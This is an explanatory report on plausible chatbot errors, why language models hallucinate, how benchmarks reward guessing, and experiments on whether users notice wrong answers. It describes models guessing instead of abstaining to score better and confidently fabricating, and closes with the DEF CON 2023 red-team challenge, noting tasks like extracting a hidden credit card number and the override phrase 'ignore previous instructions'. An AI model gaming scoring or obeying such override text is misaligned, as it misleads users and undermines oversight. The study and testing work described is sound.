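# Plausible chatbot errors that users cannot recognize as wrong

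## What plausible errors are and why chatbots make them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions fluently on almost any subject, and some of their answers are wrong. A *plausible error* is a wrong answer that a user without special knowledge has no visible reason to doubt. Suppose a man with a new slow cooker asks a chatbot how to cook dried red kidney beans in it. The chatbot answers that he should soak them overnight, rinse them, cover them with fresh water and cook them on low for eight hours, adding salt only at the end. This advice may make him sick, because red kidney beans contain a toxin that a proper boil destroys, and a slow cooker on low may never get hot enough. But the instructions are specific, the detail about salt sounds like it comes from experience, and nothing suggests that a step is missing.

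Researchers usually call such answers hallucinations, though they disagree on what the word covers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods in general, while other writers use it only for text that goes beyond a source document, whether or not that text is false. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) lists about a dozen overlapping types of error, but three are enough for someone who has to catch them. In a *fabrication*, the chatbot invents something that does not exist, such as a court case, a study or a software package. A *misstatement* is an error about something real, such as citing a genuine court case for a point it did not decide. An *omission* leaves out something that changes what the reader ought to do, even though every remaining sentence may be true.

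| | Fabrication | Misstatement | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A court decision that no court ever issued | A real decision cited for a point it did not decide | A sound account of the right to appeal, without the filing deadline |
| Medicine | A clinical trial that nobody ran | The adult dose of a real drug, given as the dose for a child | Ibuprofen for a sore back, with no warning for people on blood thinners |
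| Code | An install command for a package that does not exist | A real but outdated hashing function, recommended as safe for passwords | A working login page that allows unlimited password attempts |
| General fact | A novel that its supposed author never wrote | The wrong opening year for a real bridge | Directions to a museum, without the fact that it closes on Mondays |

A single search often exposes a fabrication, as with the invented decisions in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. A misstatement about a real decision is harder to catch because a search will find the decision, and someone has to read it to notice the error. An omission leaves nothing to search for, so the reader must already have some idea of what belongs in the answer. The error in the bean recipe is an omission, and newer models still make this kind of error. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence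 Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about code, where the new model was more likely to leave out key facts.

### Who can recognize an error

Whether anyone recognizes an error depends on the person as much as on the error. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and any reader can see that there is one. They also asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai was born in the autumn, so he could tell that all three were wrong. A stranger who asked once would have seen a single well-formed date, with nothing to show that it was wrong.

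*Competence to judge* is the knowledge, tools and time a person needs to tell whether a given answer is right. It depends on both the person and the answer. A cardiologist has it for answers about beta blockers but may lack it completely for answers about her lease.

There are three ways to judge an answer. One is to know the subject already, which takes no extra work when reading but may have required years of training. Of the three, this is the one askers can use least often, because people mostly ask about what they do not know.

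Another way is to look the answer up. The reader first has to pick out the sentence that needs checking. Checking a date then takes a minute, while a point of law may take an afternoon and sometimes requires a paid database. For some questions, even a diligent search fails. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, experts with PhDs score 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and skilled non-experts score only 34% despite having web access. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. The question writers set out to defeat web searches, so the result reflects unusually hard lookups and is a poor guide to ordinary queries.

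The remaining way to check an answer is to use it and see what happens. This takes no expertise, but the user has to live with the consequences if the answer is wrong. Some errors also stay hidden after the answer is used. Code that crashes usually does so within seconds, but insecure code runs normally until somebody attacks it. A tenant learns that legal advice was wrong only if the landlord contests it. The cook who followed bad advice about beans and fell ill a few hours after dinner may blame the chicken instead.

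People assigned to find faults can also judge answers by appearance. Oliveira and colleagues had evaluators assess answers from several anonymized chatbots over three rounds. Although the evaluators had a checklist, unlike the man with the slow cooker, they often confused correctness with relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring sheets between rounds, so it is hard to say how much of this shift came from the difficulty of the material.

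### How a false sentence comes out fluent

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. (Strictly, it predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.) The program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come first from *pretraining*, in which developers adjust the model until its predictions fit an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false and provides only examples of fluent language.

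Soaking overnight and cooking on low for eight hours is reasonable advice for chickpeas but dangerous for kidney beans, which contain a toxin that a slow cooker on low may not get hot enough to destroy. A chatbot can write the dangerous recipe as fluently as the safe one because fluency comes from patterns the two share, such as grammar, tone and the order of the steps.

Such facts are harder to learn than spelling, which chatbots almost never get wrong because it follows regular patterns that recur throughout the training text. OpenAI compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets. With enough examples, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to identify a pet's birthday from a photograph, however many examples it gets, because birthdays follow no pattern.

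Kalai and colleagues made a theorem of this. Imagine a sorting task in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones drawn at random, and the job is to tell which are which. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as true if the model gives it more probability than an even spread over all the false statements would. A model that seldom produced falsehoods would therefore also sort well, and where good sorting is impossible, so is error-free writing. For a pretrained model the result is

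error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of acceptable responses to a question, E is the number of false ones, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. For a birthday, V/E is tiny because there are only two acceptable responses, the right date and "I don't know", against 364 wrong dates. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, sorting true dates from false ones is close to guessing at random, with an error rate near one half. The formula then gives an error rate near 100% for the model's own answers about such birthdays.

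Kalai and colleagues estimated how many facts are in that position using a method from Alan Turing, who used the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The birthday of somebody mentioned only in one obituary is at risk, while Einstein's is not because it appears many times.

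The resulting errors can be very convincing. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of them searching the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. Kalai works on machine learning, so all three titles are believable, but none is correct. The years are also wrong, since the dissertation dates from 2001.

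The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors. Real text contains many, so the actual minimum error rate should be higher. But this minimum applies only to pretrained models. A program that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise returned "I don't know" would never be wrong. Any finished chatbot can also *abstain*, or say that it does not know instead of giving an answer, which raises the question of why chatbots do not abstain more.

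### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly on human approval, and compare versions on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Kalai and colleagues blame much of the problem on how benchmarks award points. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. This is true even of guessing a birthday at random, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

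They propose to charge for wrong answers and to print the price in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) reduces this to p − t, so answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

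Take t = 0.75. A wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it loses 0.6 points and would do better to abstain. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which does not follow from its own formula and would put the break-even point at two thirds. It is a misstatement of just the kind that readers pass over.)

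OpenAI's published scores for two of its 2025 models show how much the scoring method matters. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini is slightly ahead, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and an abstention earns 0, o4-mini scores −201 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −56.

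The argument is mathematically hard to fault, but it concerns incentives and leaves open how much of the present error rate comes from scoring and how much from the rest of training. The remedy also requires a model whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues reprint measurements in which GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but less closely after the reinforcement learning that followed.

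### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall in fields including law, health and software, penalizes wrong answers. At its launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to get a difficult question wrong than right. The leading models now give considerably more right answers than wrong ones, but they still differ greatly in how readily they guess. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put the rate of guessing at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists rates from late October of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

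These percentages are easy to misread. The firm calls the figure a hallucination rate and divides the wrong answers by all the questions that the model did not answer correctly, whether its response was wrong, partial or an abstention. A rate of 59% therefore does not mean that 59% of the answers are wrong. For three of the models the published scores allow a conversion into terms closer to what a user meets. (Claude's accuracy here is worked out from its guessing rate and its net score of 48, taking the net score as right answers minus wrong ones. The last column ignores partial answers.)

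| Model | Guessing rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Chance that a definite answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65 | about 17 | about 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose Claude Opus 5.5, but for someone who cannot check the answers, the last column probably matters most.

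The benchmark's questions are hard, and before taking these measurements Artificial Analysis removed the ones most models had mastered. Everyday error rates should therefore be lower, but they are not zero. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%.

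The hallucination rates that developers publish can differ widely from those measured by outside testers. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch-day announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that it first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% about three hours later. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI's and Artificial Analysis's results conflict without knowing which questions each asked and which total each divided by to get its rate.

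Unlike benchmark testers, members of the public usually do not already know the right answers to the questions they ask. In *crowd probing*, many users, organized or not, test a publicly available chatbot and report the faults they find. A plausible error appears in those reports only if someone who sees it knows enough to judge it and takes the trouble to report it.

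## How to measure whether users notice a wrong answer

To measure what share of plausible errors users miss, a tester must show people answers already known to be wrong and count how many they fail to notice. Researchers have done this with medical advice and with programmers, but the simplest experiments use general factual questions.

### The procedure

The tester first chooses questions with established answers, which can be difficult. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked people which country has the most forest per head. Suriname was the right answer during the experiment, but Guyana overtook it soon afterwards. They also asked in what year a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. They counted 2009 (France) as right and 2000 (Estonia) as wrong, though they concede that sources disagree and that 2000 would be right if the question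 were worded slightly differently. A participant who chose 2000 may therefore have known the subject well. Every answer needs a source and a date, and someone should try to defend the wrong answer before the experiment starts.

Next, the tester prepares a right and a wrong answer to each question that are otherwise alike. For the kidney beans, only the right answer would include the boil, but both would have the same tone and the same line about salt. If the wrong answers were shorter or clumsier, people could reject them without noticing the error. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, used three chatbots to write one right, one slightly wrong and one very wrong answer to each of 54 questions. They checked the answers by hand and then had two language models confirm that neither wrong answer implied the right one.

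Participants should be people who would ask these questions in real life. Most experimenters recruit paid participants online, who are a fair stand-in for the public on trivia but a poor one for tenants facing eviction. Each participant should see a question only once, because anyone who saw both versions would spot the difference. Rotating the versions among participants gives each version about the same number of readers. Prepared answers can still feel like a live chat. In the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants clicked a button and the stored text appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it.

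The tester then records whether people accept each answer, how confident they are and whether they check it. Asking "Is this right?" is the simplest way to record acceptance, but the question invites doubt. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had rated one headline for accuracy became better at telling true headlines from false ones. Yazan and colleagues instead had participants answer multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's answer on the screen, and counted a match as agreement. Some matches happen by chance, or because the participant already held the same false belief. A control group answering without a chatbot would show how often this happens, but their experiment did not include one.

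Software should record whether users check answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and logged whether they used the mouse to check the citations. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had at least one citation, just under 10%. Interviews give a more favorable picture. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT. Most said they could judge its accuracy on subjects they knew, and others said they relied on outside checks.

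Finally, experts judge the same answers under the same conditions. If the experts also accept most of the wrong answers, either the errors are hard for everyone or the answer key is faulty. If they accept very few, the difference between the groups shows how much specialist knowledge would help. The experiments below had no expert group, so they can show that ordinary people miss errors but not how many of those errors a specialist would have caught.

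### The false acceptance rate and d′

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that users judge to be right. If users see 100 wrong answers and judge 60 of them to be right, their false acceptance rate is 60%.

The false acceptance rate can mislead on its own. A sceptic who distrusts chatbots and rejects every answer has a rate of 0%, the same as a perfect expert. The difference between them appears only when they also judge right answers, which the sceptic also rejects.

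A second measure, *d′* (pronounced "d prime"), takes the right answers into account. It comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The formula is

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the example, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(60%) is 0.25, so d′ is about 1.0. A d′ of 0 means people accept wrong answers as often as right ones.

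Suppose the tester sternly warns the same users that chatbots make things up, and this makes them warier but no better at telling wrong answers from right ones. The other rows of the table are also invented, for comparison.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the example | 90% | 60% | 1.0 |
| The same users after the warning | 40% | 10% | 1.0 |
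| People who cannot tell the difference | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Experts | 95% | 5% | 3.3 |

The warning cuts the false acceptance rate from 60% to 10%, but users now reject 60% of the right answers, and d′ is unchanged. A tester should report both the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that users accept, and d′, which measures how well users can tell wrong answers from right ones.

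The false acceptance rate and d′ are both imprecise in small experiments. With 100 answers of each kind, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70% for a false acceptance rate of 60%, and about 0.6 to 1.4 for a d′ of 1.0. The true intervals are wider if each person judges several answers, because one trusting participant then affects many of the judgments. A share of 0% or 100% makes d′ infinite, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number shown before calculating. Computing d′ for each person is also useful, because an average near chance might hide a few good judges. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes this step in a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones.

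### Judging from the answer alone

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's belief in chatbot answers with the models' confidence, a probability computed inside the model that users normally don't see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own short answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". They picked questions across the whole range of model confidence. Each of the 301 participants read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

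In the first set of experiments, 122 people saw explanations in the chatbots' normal style. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.50 on this measure, called AUC. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful. Participants also generally overestimated the chatbots' accuracy.

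AUC converts to d′ as √2 × z(AUC). *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of language models as judges of text, also uses this conversion. People's d′ is between 0.3 and 0.4, and the models' is roughly 1. At a d′ of 0.33, someone who accepts 90% of right answers would also accept about 83% of wrong ones.

Participants chose the chatbot's option on 82% of the multiple-choice questions. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the chatbot had been right in 39%. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were not significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

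In the second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging it. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Wording also had a strong effect, with "I am not sure" lowering people's confidence in the answer. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's real confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected these cases afterwards from existing data, so a chatbot that adjusted its wording live might do better or worse. Although participants now had a better idea of when to doubt the chatbot, their own answers did not improve, because they did not know what to answer instead.

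Citations can also make an answer more believable. Voters on public chatbot-comparison sites like them, and Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were picked at random from other participants' questions. Relevant citations raised trust further. Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Checking may expose faults, or people who already doubt an answer may be more likely to check it, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

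### When people can search

Outside a laboratory, people can check a chatbot's answer against other sources. Yazan and colleagues allowed this in a study that gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, with a chatbot's answer already displayed beside each one. Participants could click a button to search Google or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Half the participants had a neutral chatbot, and half had a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis.

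Whether people checked an answer depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. Overall, people were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, as one would expect if the errors gave no visible reason for doubt.

The table compares the results for right and wrong answers. It gives the factor by which each feature multiplied the odds of agreeing with the chatbot, calculated from the published coefficients. For every feature except warmth, the factor is for an increase of one standard deviation.

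| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot instead of neutral | 1.9 (not significant) | 2.1 |
| More trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| More familiarity with the topic | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Question seems harder for a chatbot | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| More knowledge of AI terms | 0.9 (not significant) | 0.9 (not significant) |

Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth raised agreement when the chatbot was wrong, but the estimated effect for right answers is almost the same size and narrowly misses statistical significance. Warmth, trust and familiarity seem to make people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, just as the stern warning in the earlier example made them less willing. Greater acceptance is still harmful when the answer is wrong.

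The experimenters controlled only the chatbot's warmth. Participants rated each question's difficulty and their familiarity with it after answering, and rated their trust after all six questions. Noticing a wrong answer may therefore have lowered the trust they reported. The sample also leans towards careful users. Many people dropped out when asked to install the extension, and the researchers removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes.

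Familiarity led people to accept more errors, but average familiarity was only about 2 on a scale of 1 to 7, so the "familiar" participants had probably heard of the subject without knowing it well. A vague memory that elephants recognize themselves in mirrors makes it easier to believe the false claim that elephants, rather than dolphins, were the first non-primates shown to do so. Neither this experiment nor the self-ratings in Steyvers and colleagues' work tests the effect of real expertise.

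When the chatbot was wrong, participants who knew more AI terms, such as "token" and "hallucination", found the right answer more often, although they were not significantly less likely to agree with the chatbot. They may have been better at weighing other sources once they had doubts.

The number of ordinary web pages people opened made no clear difference to their accuracy. Overall, people tended to be more accurate when they consulted other AI tools. This link was clear when the first chatbot had been right, but too weak to distinguish from chance when it had been wrong.

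Nahar and colleagues got better results with search. They asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of nine answers. One group saw only the answers, another saw three Google results beside each answer, and the third searched for themselves. Both search groups rated wrong answers lower than the first group did. Those who searched for themselves also rated right answers higher, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

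The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Yazan and colleagues looked for questions on which web pages conflict and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer, so anyone who searched was likely to find the same error. Nahar and colleagues took their questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, which many web pages correct. Searching helps when the web has a clear answer, so a test of whether users can check a chatbot should include both kinds of questions.

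### Errors in open conversations

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the questions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, instead looked at what users chose to ask. They drew 50 conversations at random from PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations in which people from many countries chose the replies they preferred. Most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of those responses had at least one error.

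Most of the errors were plausible, such as figures that were slightly off and invented book titles credited to real authors. Two errors concerned health, and in one of them the chatbot understated how many women in the United States die from pregnancy. In two cases the user picked the reply with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it invented something. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda, which shows why doubt alone is a poor sign that a user can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

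Nine out of twelve is 75%, but with so few responses the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 91%. The researchers spent at most 30 minutes on each claim and treated any they could not trace as probably unsubstantiated, so a few true but obscure statements may have counted as errors. A preference for one reply also does not prove that the user believed all of it. The check shows that ordinary conversations contain plausible errors, but it cannot give a false acceptance rate.

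The study by Oliveira and colleagues cannot show whether users notice wrong answers either, because its three evaluators belonged to the research team. It does show that people looking for errors can miss them. In the last round, the researchers asked about things that did not exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes UNESCO had supposedly made in the field. None of the evaluators reported this speculation. Throughout the study, they tended to rate long answers with many references highly, even when the references were poor. They also disagreed widely. One answer about a travel schedule received the lowest, middle and highest scores for relevance.

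### Would people do better in real life?

Participants lose nothing by believing a false statement about forests, and they might read more carefully if mistakes had consequences for them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, as part of five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. Their chatbot nearly always got these details wrong. Participants could always answer "I don't know".

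In one of the experiments, people without a chatbot gave that answer 32% of the time, and people who could consult one gave it 2% of the time. In other groups, which earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question, the shares were 41% without a chatbot and 8% with one. Among people with access to the chatbot, the money raised the share of right answers from 11% to 16%, still well below the 27% or 28% among people without it. In another experiment, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 30 to 76 when no money was at stake, and from 38 to 74 when money was at stake.

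Money therefore helped a little. Only ten cents was at stake, and higher stakes, such as a sick child or an eviction notice, might help more. Because almost all the advice was wrong, the experiments also cannot show whether the money made people better at telling wrong advice from right or only more wary of all advice.

Experiments may also make people more suspicious than usual by showing them many wrong answers, and so understate how often people miss errors in daily life. Wrong answers made up between 37% and 50% of the total in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, half in Yazan and colleagues' and two thirds in Nahar and colleagues'. Everyday chatbot use should involve far fewer. The share of wrong answers does not directly change the false acceptance rate or d′, because acceptance rates are calculated separately for right and wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues found no clear rise in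 wariness, but they asked only six questions.

A tester can measure the effect of the error rate by giving different groups different proportions of wrong answers. At a realistic 5%, collecting judgements on 100 wrong answers means showing 2,000 answers. Changing only what participants believe about the proportion requires fewer answers. *Represented but misread* tested whether telling language models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts they saw came from AI changed how readily they answered "AI" without changing how well they could tell the texts apart.

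The mix of right and wrong answers also affects the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the users from the worked example see equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 60 of every 150 answers they accept are wrong, or 40%. If only 5% of all answers are wrong, the figure falls to about 3%, although the users are no better at spotting errors. A low rate of wrong answers among accepted ones may therefore reflect the chatbot's accuracy rather than the users' ability to spot errors.

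The age of the models is harder to account for. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and Nahar and colleagues used GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Yazan and colleagues planned to reuse questions that earlier chatbots had failed, but current chatbots answered most of them correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models were often right, but all three failed the hardest question.

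The errors that remain are probably subtler, which would raise the false acceptance rate because subtle errors are harder to notice. Nahar and colleagues' participants rated slightly wrong answers as more accurate than very wrong ones. A chatbot that admits when it is unsure would lower the rate, if people respond as they did to Steyvers and colleagues' reworded explanations. To find out which effect is larger for a current model, a tester would have to run the experiment on wrong answers the model really gives, in its own wording.

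## What public probing of chatbots finds and misses

Members of the public who probe a chatbot have no list of correct answers to check against, so they must recognize faults themselves. This works very well for certain faults. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects cases in which users of search engines, photo apps and review sites exposed harms, some of which professional testers had missed.

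In one case, a researcher named Madland posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site automatically cropped it to show only Madland. He posted that result too. Other users then tried their own photographs and compared results, only some of which fitted the pattern. Twitter had tested its software for bias before release but had not found the problem.

In what Shen and colleagues call *everyday algorithm auditing*, a user notices something wrong during ordinary use and tells others, the group tests ideas about the cause, and ideally the company fixes it. Users don't need to know how the algorithm works to do this. Professional auditors may lack the background to recognize a harm, or may not foresee how people will use the system. One team spent months removing gender and racial bias from its image-captioning software and learned only after launch that the software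 labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

### Faults that the people affected can recognize

Nearly all the cases concern unfair or offensive treatment. When Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as gorillas, he could see without looking anything up that the label was wrong and insulting. Creators of LGBTQ+ videos lost a lot of advertising income because of how YouTube treated their videos, and they could see the loss in their own accounts. These users could recognize the problems because they involved their own friends and money, whereas someone reading a recipe for kidney beans has no such personal knowledge to check it against.

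The mislabelled mosque is a less clear-cut case, because "church" is also a factual error. A stranger might accept the caption, but anyone who prays there would reject it at once. So crowds can also catch factual errors if the answer reaches someone who knows the truth from daily life. Adam Kalai could reject three wrong dates for his birthday, and people who live near a museum know which day it closes. Far fewer people know from daily life how hot a slow cooker gets or which court decisions are genuine.

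Shen and colleagues studied cases in which users had found something, so their collection shows that everyday auditing can succeed but not how often it fails. Researchers or programmers, who are not typical users, started several of the cases, including the one about Twitter, although they came across the faults during ordinary use.

Guidance can help less experienced people contribute. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) began with a pilot in which 11 people looked for harmful pictures from the AI image generator Stable Diffusion. Ten had never used such a program. One asked for "An African man and his car", suspected a bias in the result, and tried the same request set in the United States and then in Africa. All 11 found seeing pictures side by side helpful. One found bias easier to spot in pictures of familiar occupations, and another had more to say about places they had lived.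 But most drew on their own experience only after the researchers told them to.

Deng and colleagues then built a system that let users compare pictures, reflect on them, discuss them with others and write structured reports. Forty-five people used it for three weeks, and ten people who develop generative AI in industry found the results useful. This is good evidence that guidance makes users' reports of bias easier to act on. Guidance may help less with factual errors. Comparing two pictures can reveal a stereotype that neither shows alone, but comparing two recipes won't reveal a missing boiling step if both leave it out.

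People can have high success rates when they test for faults they know well. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people who are themselves targets of stereotyping spent about 45 minutes each trying to draw harmful output from a language model, using only a chat window and their own experience. Of their 82 attempts, 52 (63%) succeeded, 14 had ambiguous results and 16 failed. This result applies only to stereotypes, though, and the same people might do no better than anyone else at finding errors in drug doses.

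### The DEF CON challenge of 2023

The largest early test of crowd probing took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. It was an exercise in *red teaming*, or attacking a system to find its weak points. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight language models. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the developers. Contestants could choose among 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number or getting a model to invent a law. When they believed a conversation had met the goal, they submitted it for grading.

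The organizers published their counts in a set of slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. Contestants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them, and the graders accepted 2,702. That is an acceptance rate of 42.3%, but the organizers printed 45.39%. They also printed an average of 3.82 conversations per user, although their own totals give 7.8. They may have averaged in some other way, but they did not explain how, so the counts are safer to cite. ITPro Today's account of the final report mistakenly gives 2,702 as the number of submissions rather than the number accepted.

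ITPro Today also gives success rates for individual challenges. The table combines three of these rates with the rules and conversation counts from the slides. The third column is inferred from the rules.

| Challenge | What the contestant had to get from the model | How the contestant could recognize success | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A wrong calculation | By using a calculator | 1,668 | 76% |
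| Geography | A claim that a made-up landmark exists | By having made up the landmark | 1,069 | 61% |
| Law | An invented or misstated US law | By looking it up on Wikipedia | 435 | 45% |

The figures of 76% for sums and 45% for legal questions describe only the conversations that contestants submitted. If a model misstated a law and the contestant believed it, the contestant had nothing to submit, so the error wasn't counted. The percentages therefore don't show how often the models got sums or legal questions wrong, or whether they were more reliable on law than on arithmetic.

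Suppose contestants receive 100 answers about US law, 20 of them wrong. They notice and submit five of the wrong answers, along with six right ones that they mistake for wrong. The graders accept 5 of the 11 submissions, or 45%. If 60 of the 100 answers were wrong but contestants still noticed only five and submitted the same 11, the acceptance rate would still be 45%, although the model had made three times as many errors.

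The lower rate for law also does not show how badly contestants judged legal answers. Graders may have rejected some submissions because the model's answer was right, but they could also reject a false answer if it could not influence people's opinions or actions, or if Wikipedia was not enough to expose it. A misstatement about a real court decision would often be rejected on the second ground, since Wikipedia covers few decisions in enough detail.

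Contestants also spent little of their effort on law. The legal challenge and a similar one about citizens' rights together drew 710 conversations, or 4% of the total, while the challenge involving a hidden credit card number drew 2,350. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, contestants had 50 minutes for the 21 tasks. Anyone who tried them all had less than two and a half minutes for each, which is enough time to check a sum but rarely enough to research a statute. None of the challenges asked for wrong medical advice, so the event doesn't show whether a crowd would recognize it.

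The challenge did show that asking questions containing a false claim is an effective way to produce errors. When one contestant asked how the world economy was affected by Qatar being the biggest iron producer, the model wrote about the country's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore", although Qatar is not a significant iron producer. By comparison, the well-known trick of telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts that ITPro Today reports.

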